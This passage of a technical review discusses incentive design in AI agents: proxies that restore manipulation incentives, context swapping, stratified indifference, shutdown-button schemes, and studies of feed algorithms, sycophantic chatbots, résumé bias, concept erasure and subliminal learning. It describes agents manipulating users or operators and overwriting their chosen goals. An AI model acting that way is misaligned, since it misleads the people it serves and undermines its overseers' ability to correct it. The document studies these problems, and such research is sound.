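All these results depend on Krueger and colleagues' assumption, built into the simulation, that exposure always increases interest. The results show that removing an incentive would not be enough if people behaved this way, but they provide no evidence that people do.

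### Moving recommenders between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues had proposed another remedy, context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them between copies during training. If a recommender works to make its users predictable, the next recommender assigned to those users gets the benefit.

The first test was a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. An agent trained to maximize only its current reward should therefore not cooperate, and ordinary learners didn't. With population-based training and a large population, agents often cooperated, although the reward was the same. Context swapping brought cooperation back down to nearly its original level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with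 ten learners and a replacement after every step.

Context swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it kept drift small at first by slowing learning. But moving between groups of users also stopped the networks from overfitting to any one group, which improved their accuracy and eventually caused more drift. The method weakened the incentive to change users but increased the side effects of serving them well.

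Farquhar and colleagues also explain why the method only weakens the incentive. The learners return to the same copies of the environment after a fixed number of steps, so they can still benefit from earlier changes. The copies also become less alike over time, whereas a path-specific objective starts each comparison from the agent's current situation.

### When the content a user likes best is also radicalising

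Farquhar and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current views, would also radicalise them. They call the change in the user's views an incentivised side effect, because the agent has an incentive to show the content that causes it.

A small example shows which recommendations a path-specific objective can prevent. A recommender makes two recommendations in a row, choosing each time between ordinary news and a video claiming that an election was stolen. The user has a 30% chance of clicking on ordinary news. Seeing one of the videos makes the user more suspicious and raises the chance of a click on the next one to 45%. The best plan depends on how much the user likes such videos at the start:

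| Chance of a click on the first video | Expected clicks from news twice | Expected clicks from videos twice | Score for videos twice with the user's views held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the user starts at 25%, an ordinary recommender shows the videos, which get fewer clicks now, in order to change the user's views and get more clicks later. A recommender with a path-specific objective gains nothing from that change, so it shows the news. If the user starts at 40%, both recommenders show the videos, because the user already prefers them and holding the user's views fixed does not alter that preference.

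The effect can also build up. If the recommender updates its baseline to the user's current views after the first video, the next video scores 45% instead of 40%. Each recommendation raises the score of the next one, even though the recommender never plans to radicalise anyone.

Some research on people suggests that the problem is realistic. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes similar stories more appealing. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a mathematical model and controlled experiments, and finds that audiences become more polarised and consume more extreme content when a ranking is personalised and rewards engagement.

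### Evidence from social media feeds

In a 2023 field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes the algorithmic feed as favouring posts that users are likely to engage with.

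Of these users, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their opinions moved in a conservative direction compared with those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
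- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. They add that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the experiment did not measure.

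The experiment on X shows that an algorithm can have a lasting influence on political attitudes that switching it off does not reveal. This asymmetry matters for anyone trying to show that political opinions are stable. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched off the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and found no detectable change in political attitudes, but the algorithms could already have influenced those attitudes.

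Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. But The News Minute reports that when researchers reordered X feeds in a 2025 experiment to show less partisan hostility, users' feelings about their opponents moved by more than two points on a 100-point scale. Affective polarisation therefore looks fairly stable over seven weeks but open to deliberate change, while opinions on current issues look less stable.

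It is less certain that the change in opinions was a side effect. If X's algorithm only predicted engagement, it had no incentive to make anyone more conservative. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that such effects depend on a platform owner's preferences, and their experiment cannot rule out a deliberate political choice.

A feed can also affect people who never use it. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that when a feed ranks posts by engagement, people learn which messages spread and gradually change what they post. An experiment that compares users of two feeds can miss this effect, because both groups read posts by the same people.

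### Evidence from chatbots and writing assistants

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) notes that researchers have done less work on chatbots that influence people without anyone intending it. Several recent experiments measure changes in how people feel about chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful with each session, and the increase was similar in every experimental group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the preference may not last.

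*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The flattering chatbot made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. A chatbot can have this effect just by trying to please its user, without any incentive to change the user's other relationships.

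Writing assistants can change political opinions too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool. Their opinions moved towards the position its suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had biased the suggestions on purpose, but an assistant could acquire a similar bias from its training data. It would then influence its users' opinions even if its only objective were to predict the next words.

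## How a correlated variable takes the protected one's place in the agent's predictions

An agent can cause a side effect without having a motive to, but a proxy can restore the motive, as happened when the delivery agent learned to predict its reward from the office screen. Armstrong and Gorman work through this problem with an example from mobile games in *Counterfactual control incentives*.

### The sword and the mace

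Many games sell weapons to their players. A matchmaking program can raise sales by matching a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matching.

Suppose the company wants to stop the program from manipulating how players rank the weapons. The company uses the design that Carey and colleagues proposed for content recommenders, and scores each match by what the player would buy if they still had their original ranking, everything else being equal. The ranking is the protected variable, and the original ranking is its baseline.

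In the first version of the example, the player knows at the start that a plain longsword and the "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom" are equally good. Losing to an opponent with the second sword, which is flashier and costs more, makes the player overrate it, while losing to one with a longsword doesn't change the ranking. Either way, the player learns that swords are useful. To score the flashy match, the program has to predict what a player who has learned this but still ranks the two swords equally will buy. It has data on many such players, because everyone it matched with a longsword is one, and they buy the cheaper sword. The program therefore gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent, so the protection works.

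Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently, and someone who sees a mace in use starts learning to fight with one. The choice of opponent now changes the player's ranking and skill together.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword |
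| Mace | Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Original, as the score assumes | Never observed |

The program needs the last row to score a mace match, but no player ever provides it. The program will predict a longsword if it has learned that the ranking drives purchases, and a mace if it has learned that skill does. Both rules fit every sale on record. Under the second rule, the program doesn't use the ranking, so holding the ranking fixed makes no difference and the program keeps pushing the mace.

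Armstrong and Gorman expect some of the incentive to survive in most realistic cases. Without data on rankings, the program would find that mace-wielding opponents, mace skill and high sales go together. Adding the rankings and holding them fixed might cancel this pattern exactly, but there is no general reason why it should. The problem comes from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In this example, a player's skill reveals the ranking completely.

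### How much of the incentive survives

A small calculation shows what happens inside the program's model. Let V be 1 if a player overrates the mace and 0 otherwise. Let K be 1 if the player has started to learn the mace and 0 otherwise. In truth only the ranking matters, and a player spends 3V dollars more than the price of a longsword. The program doesn't know this, and it fits the model

$$\text{extra spending} = aV + bK$$

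Since V equals K for every player in the data, any a and b that add up to 3 fit perfectly. The program then scores each match with V held at 0. A longsword match scores 0 and a mace match scores b, so b is the part of the incentive that remains.

| a | b | Score of a mace match | Effect of holding V fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1 | The program avoids maces |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | The incentive disappears |
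| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Half the incentive remains |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | Nothing changes |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | The incentive grows |

These rows fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the training method. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such models, adds a penalty of λ(a² + b²) to discourage large coefficients. With a very small λ, the result is the pair with the smallest sum of squares for which a + b = 3, which is a = b = 1.5.

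Half the incentive may be enough to make the program choose the mace. If both kinds of opponent are equally easy to find, it does so whenever b is above zero. If finding a mace-wielding opponent costs 2 dollars, the protected program has an expected loss of 0.5 dollars and chooses the longsword, while an unprotected one still has an expected gain of 1 dollar.

The split between a and b can also change for reasons unrelated to how players behave. Suppose the company records skill on a scale from 0 to 10. A coefficient a tenth as large now has the same effect on the prediction, so ridge regression relies almost entirely on skill, and holding the ranking fixed leaves 2.97 of the 3 dollars in place. Adding proxies also weakens the protection. If the company returns to the first scale but records eight more variables that always match the ranking, ridge regression gives each of the ten variables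 a coefficient of 0.3, and holding the ranking fixed removes only a tenth of the incentive.

### Getting data that separate the two

The company could find out which variable matters by studying players for whom V and K differ. For example, it could teach some players to use the mace in a practice arena, so that they gain the skill but keep their original ranking. These players spend nothing extra, which pushes b towards zero. With 50 players who lost to a mace and λ = 1, ridge regression gives:

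| Players taught in the arena | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 2.89 | 0.06 |

Real purchases are noisier than this. In ordinary regression, the variance of the estimate of b is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between V and K. With a correlation of 0.9, the company needs about five times as many players as it would with no correlation, and with 0.99 about fifty times as many. If the correlation is exactly 1, the company cannot estimate b with any number of players.

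If the effects of ranking and skill don't simply add up, the company may also need data from players who overrate the mace without having learned to use it. To get that data, it would have to mislead players on purpose, which is what it wanted to stop the program from doing.

Waiting for exceptions to turn up by themselves takes less effort but can mislead the program. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace because it looks good. If artists are the only players in the data with mace skill and the original ranking, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 3. The program then plans for every player as if they were an artist.

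Armstrong and Gorman say that an agent that reasons from such unlikely worlds may behave sensibly or absurdly. For the sensible case, they cite *JFK was not assassinated*, a post about an agent certain that nobody ever assassinated President Kennedy. If the agent had been in charge of security in Dallas before the assassination, it would have sent the Secret Service home. But the post warns that an agent that believes the impossible may not differ much from one that doesn't.

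Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if other variables act as proxies for it. For recommenders, they suggested training the click predictor on users who had each seen only one post, so that it would have no examples of tastes that earlier posts had changed. This doesn't help in the game, because players buy their weapons after the first match has changed their ranking.

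Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs, commented that the one-post rule would work but would leave very little training data, so recommendations might become much worse. A platform usually has to infer tastes from clicks pooled across many users. Pooling makes it hard to tell a user's original tastes from those the platform has produced.

Another of Holtman's examples shows what is at stake. A recommender offers five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first link they don't click. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. The chance for a first panda post is only 40%, but reading it makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. With tastes held fixed, the recommender chooses cats. But suppose its click predictor has learned to rely on what the user clicked last, which is a good proxy for a new love of pandas:

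| How the recommender predicts clicks | Expected clicks, five cat posts | Expected clicks, five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's actual tastes | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| With tastes held fixed | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| With tastes held fixed, but relying on the last click | 0.97 | 2.00 |

### Side effect or manipulation

Tom Everitt, who helped introduce control incentives, accepted the criticism but classed this kind of influence as a side effect. Such side effects are especially likely when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy produces.

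Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than that, since the agent can act just as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose. Everitt agreed there might be subtleties.

The theorem about V still holds, but the regression gives the program a reason to control skill. In the true model of the game, skill has no effect on purchases, and with V held fixed, the program has no incentive to control skill or V. In the fitted model with b = 1.5, a chain of arrows leads from the match through skill to predicted sales, so the program has an ordinary instrumental control incentive on skill. It deliberately picks mace-wielding opponents, and every match it arranges also makes a player overrate the mace.

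Farquhar and colleagues connect the problem to the stability of the protected variable. But an agent that follows a proxy systematically pushes the protected variable towards the values that used to bring in reward, so a variable that withstands accidental disturbances may still be at risk.

In the example's first diagram, a single arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase hid the player's skill. Another commenter wondered whether the design would work if some route to the purchase had no variables on it. Holtman replied that anyone can replace an arrow with a chain of variables, or a chain with an arrow, without changing the predictions. A diagram may therefore show no proxy only because it leaves out detail.

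Holtman's own approach is to hold skill fixed as well. In the regression, a mace match then scores 0 whatever a and b are. This also stops the program from using skill for good purposes, such as finding opponents from whom a beginner can learn. The program could still raise sales in other ways, such as by choosing an opponent who steals belongings that the player must then replace. Designers could hold more variables fixed, but each one makes the program worse at raising sales, and Holtman remarks that choosing opponents with a random number generator would be less trouble. Holtman prefers to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it.

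### When the agent controls only a correlation

An agent can also gain by changing how two variables go together. *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes an agent that will maximise one of two utility functions, u or v. People have written their choice on a piece of paper, and the agent will read it in an hour. An ordinary agent would overwrite the paper with whichever function is easier to maximise. Armstrong's "stratified indifference" judges each action by the function that people would have chosen if the agent had done nothing:

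$$E_s(a) = P_\varnothing(u)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,u}[u \mid a] + P_\varnothing(v)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,v}[v \mid a]$$

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and $\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,u}$ is an average over the worlds in which doing nothing would have led people to choose u. Overwriting the paper does not change which worlds these are, so the agent gains nothing by doing so.

Stratified indifference was meant to stop an agent from gaining by tying people's choice of its utility function to a lottery. In the example from *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, people choose between u and v, and the agent has a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise the chosen function to 1. Otherwise, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. If the agent makes people choose u exactly when the ticket wins, one standard form of compensation credits it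 with a utility of 1. Under stratified indifference, this plan is worth 0.3, while leaving people alone is worth 0.325.

Armstrong later found a case that fits the idea less well. Two events each have a probability of one half, and the agent can't change either probability, only the correlation between them. In the delivery company, the first event might be the operators' choice each morning of whether parcels in the north or the south of the city will count, and the second might be which side the van is on. The van is always on the wrong side if the agent does nothing and always on the right side if it acts.

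| Operators choose | Van if the agent does nothing | Score | Van if the agent acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 0 | North | 1 |
| South | North | 0 | South | 1 |

The operators still choose the north half the time and the van is still there half the time, but the agent's stratified score has risen from 0 to 1. Armstrong remarks that this behaviour seems sensible, since it amounts to waiting until the human choice is clear and then serving it. But it doesn't quite fit the formal idea of indifference.

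The calculation assumes that the operators choose first and the agent then moves the van. Suppose instead that the van is already on one side and the agent persuades the operators to choose that side. The choices and positions match just as often as before, so only the causal order distinguishes an agent that follows the operators' choice from one that influences it. Stratified indifference now gives the agent 0, because it uses the side the operators would have chosen without the agent.

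When people change their minds because of what the agent does, they may have learned something from it, or it may have manipulated them. *Simplified explanation of stratification* concludes that a causal diagram alone probably can't distinguish the two.

### Tying indifference to an independent event

To avoid having to list every possible proxy, Armstrong and Gorman suggest making the agent indifferent to a random future event that is independent of the agent's current actions, as in Armstrong's 2010 proposal with explosives. No present variable carries information about such an event, so none can act as a proxy for it.

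Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant. If the agent could work out in advance that the explosives were certain to go off, the correction would have to use the average utility of worlds that had become impossible, and computing that average would mean dividing zero by zero.

The 2017 paper on indifference methods, which Armstrong wrote with Xavier O'Rourke, defines the requirement exactly. An event X is "unriggable" if its expected probability, given any history h, is the same under every policy:

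$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi'$$

Their example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who arrive are adults, and a person's looks correctly indicate their age two-thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks a random 1% of attendees, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

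The wristbands are supposed to indicate age, but the robot controls who wears them. It expects about 0.50 per attendee if it gives them only to people who look like adults and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution bases the drinks reward on the human checks. The robot gets a reward of 1 for serving a drink if a human checked the person and the person has a valid ID, −1 if a human checked and the person has no valid ID, and 0 otherwise. The robot can't influence who gets checked, and it can't tell whether a check took place unless it sees a correction. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

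Another version bases the reward on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. This also works in the example, but Armstrong and Gorman are less sure that what would have happened under another policy is independent of the other variables the agent considers. It also gives people no direct control over the agent, because what they actually do doesn't affect the reward.

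Independence causes a problem when people are supposed to use the button themselves. *The best value indifference method so far* revisits the shutdown button tied to rare quantum events. A rare event pressing the button is not really the same as a person pressing it, and the agent acts as if a genuine press were impossible. People who press the button and see nothing happen are likely to resist. Their resistance lowers the agent's expected reward or gives it a reason to manipulate them, which the design was meant to prevent.

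The same post instead proposes correcting the agent's beliefs by calculating how far an action would shift the agent's average estimate of which goal is right, then subtracting that shift. The agent can still learn from what it observes, and it gains nothing from the lottery trick. However, the corrections can accumulate until the agent pursues a goal other than the one people want.

Designers can use independent events only where they can create them. They can connect a random device to a shutdown button, and a venue can choose at random whose ID to check. But a game company can't make a player's opinion of a mace independent of the matches the player has lost to opponents using one.

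## What removing sensitive attributes from machine-learning systems has shown about proxies

Programs that screen job or loan applications are often supposed to ignore race, gender and other sensitive traits. Other inputs can act as proxies for these traits, just as a player's skill was a proxy for the ranking of weapons. Researchers usually know the traits of every person in their test data, so they can measure how much the proxies reveal about them.

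### Leaving the trait out

The simplest remedy, fairness through unawareness, is to delete the sensitive trait from the program's inputs. It fails when the program can infer the trait from the remaining inputs. Often several inputs each contain a little information about the trait, so deleting any one of them makes little difference. Researchers call this redundant encoding.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, looked for it in language models that screen résumés. They started with 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, with no names on them, and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, but no job required them. The researchers then removed the details step by step and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The scores below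 are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. Because the researchers removed languages last, the results don't show whether other details, such as volunteering at a mosque, would have revealed ethnicity without them. Information about gender was repeated across the activities, volunteering and hobbies.

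The 18 models in the study also treated the groups differently. When each model compared the altered résumés with the originals, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés suggesting a Chinese man most often did best, and those suggesting Indian or Malay applicants tended to do worst. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the results show how models respond to strong clues, not how much a typical résumé reveals about an applicant's group.

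Proxies can also be too subtle for a person to notice. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues combined each of 30 anonymous job profiles with 40 names and had five language models write résumés from them in German. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could still reliably tell the résumés written for men's names from those written for women's. The models had used slightly different words for the two groups, although the words were gender-neutral and meant the same thing. The classifier was much worse at telling résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

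### A causal definition of proxy discrimination

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions that rely on statistics, causes or intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly right. The causal definition by Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, is the closest to the causal diagrams used for agents. In their framework, a proxy is a variable that the sensitive trait influences and that designers think should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A predictor R does not discriminate on the basis of a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

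$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

As in Taylor's objective, $do$ means setting the variable from outside.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by their score X on a written test in English. Let P be 1 if an applicant speaks another language at home and 0 otherwise, and suppose that speaking another language at home lowers X by 10 points. The employer never looks at P, but changing P from 0 to 1 still lowers the applicant's score by 10 points.

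Kilbertus and colleagues work out the remedy for a linear model. The test score is $X = \alpha A + \beta P + N$, where A is the sensitive trait and N is chance, and the predictor is $R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$. Setting P to p gives

$$R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\,p + \lambda_X(\alpha A + N)$$

The proxy has no effect only if $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$. Here β is −10 and $\lambda_X$ is 1, so the employer has to add 10 points for applicants who speak another language at home, which requires looking at the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that unawareness is enough when no chain of arrows leads from the proxy to any other input.

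The corrected predictor still depends on A, perhaps because some groups go to worse schools. A stricter criterion in the same paper treats every route from the trait to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a variable people accept as a justification. The paper's example is Berkeley admissions, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate because they applied to more competitive departments. People who accept the choice of department as a justification would not call that route discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that one cannot in general tell from statistics on the trait, the inputs and the outcomes whether a predictor meets this criterion, because different causal diagrams can produce the same statistics. The game company had the same difficulty when two rules about skill and ranking fitted every sale on record.

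### Training a network to discard the trait

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a more active remedy on networks far smaller than today's language models. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the numbers for a simple task, such as labeling the tweet positive or negative. A second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers. The encoder's training aimed to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

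The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the trait:

| Task | Trait | New network's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | New network's accuracy, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
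| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary without discarding all the information about race. On tweets that neither network had seen in training, the new network recovered race slightly more often, 59.7% of the time instead of 56.0%. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

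The encoder's task did not require the trait, because the researchers had balanced the data so that each group wrote the same number of tweets of each kind. When they unbalanced the data, an encoder trained without an adversary revealed even more about the trait, and the new network correctly predicted race 73.5% of the time from the output of the encoder trained on the positive-or-negative task. However, the race labels were based partly on the words in the tweets, which made race unusually easy to predict from text.

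### Judging people by their dialect

Training a model to avoid racist statements can also leave a proxy in place. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, including GPT-4. They showed each model tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. Many of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, and the researchers never mentioned race.

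When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its strongest associations for writers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

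Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' top words for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not significant. The feedback seems to have improved what the model said about race without changing how it responded to dialect, although the study compared just two models on this point.

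Later studies find the same bias in newer models but disagree about its size. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Telling the models which dialect they were reading widened the gap further, whereas the models in the 2024 study gave more favourable answers when researchers named the racial group. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not consistently reduce it in side-by-side comparisons.

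In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten open-weight models to judge people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English with more negative words when judging roommates, and nine did when judging neighbours. But the average effects were small, and only modestly larger than those of a trivial difference such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some of the effects may reflect confusion more than prejudice. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made the models more likely to call a roommate both "loud" and "quiet".

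*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces part of the problem to how companies train language models. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from the training text, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, also tend to give lower scores to texts in the dialect.

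### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure removes a trait from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the trait, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives every group the same average embedding.

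A linear predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The paper proves that when the groups have equal averages, no linear predictor of the trait can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The guarantee holds only when the averages are equal.

A small example shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose an embedding is a single number, always 0 for people in group A and equally often −1 or 1 for people in group B. Both groups average 0, so if they are the same size, logistic regression gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group B. But squaring the number identifies everyone's group. Even the rule "group B if the number is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time, which the guarantee allows because it covers only convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not one.

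*LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear predictor will damage the embeddings unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the embeddings could contain the trait in encrypted form. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the formula, so averages may still be unequal in new data.

The researchers tested the method on short biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession from embeddings from the language model BERT. Erasing gender lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women in the same profession also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the embeddings with gender erased, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the measure rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement even though the classifier was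 linear.

This can happen because men and women may have the same average embedding overall but different averages within a profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that the two kinds of equality conflict whenever the task and the trait are related. Their example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Let $m_1$ be the average embedding of patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ that of patients without one. If tubes make no difference to either average, then the average for patients with tubes differs from the average for patients without them by

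$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where β is how much more common a collapsed lung is among patients with tubes. The difference is zero only if β is zero or the embeddings contain no linear information about the diagnosis.

In the hospital data, He and colleagues found that after LEACE, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This happened even though an attacker who saw only the embeddings was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis, which would normally look like success. A version of the method that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost to LEACE and leaked little more than LEACE within each diagnosis. This version is not designed to hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about tubes.

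### Traits that pass through filtered data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the resulting sequences after checking that none mentions cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is sometimes the cat. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the effect also appeared in the original experiments with computer code and written reasoning.

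In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument that, under suitable conditions, training a student on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the trait passes only if teacher and student start from the same weights. If so, the numbers would be a proxy for the trait only between closely related models.

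More recent experiments suggest that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more than every student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them |
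|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the numbers around them. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models, so part of the signal there must come from something other than frequency.

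The filter in these experiments removes everything a person would recognise as a mention of the trait. Someone listing proxies for "likes cats" would probably not include how often a model picks each number.

### From classifiers to agents

These experiments show that information about a trait can survive attempts to remove it, but they do not show how often a planning agent would exploit a proxy. A résumé screener uses existing correlations and cannot change an applicant's ethnicity, but the matchmaking program for mobile games can give a player a skill and change the player's ranking of weapons at the same time.

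A fair screener should not use the sensitive trait at all, but an indifferent agent may use the protected variable as long as it gains nothing from changing it. A news recommender, for example, has to use its users' tastes, so erasing them from its model would remove more than the designers want.

Designers of agents also tend to have worse data. Adversarial training and LEACE both need examples labelled with the trait, but nobody has a reliable record of which users' beliefs a recommender has manipulated. Without such labels, designers could not run the test that exposed the leak in the 2018 experiments.

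### When removal works

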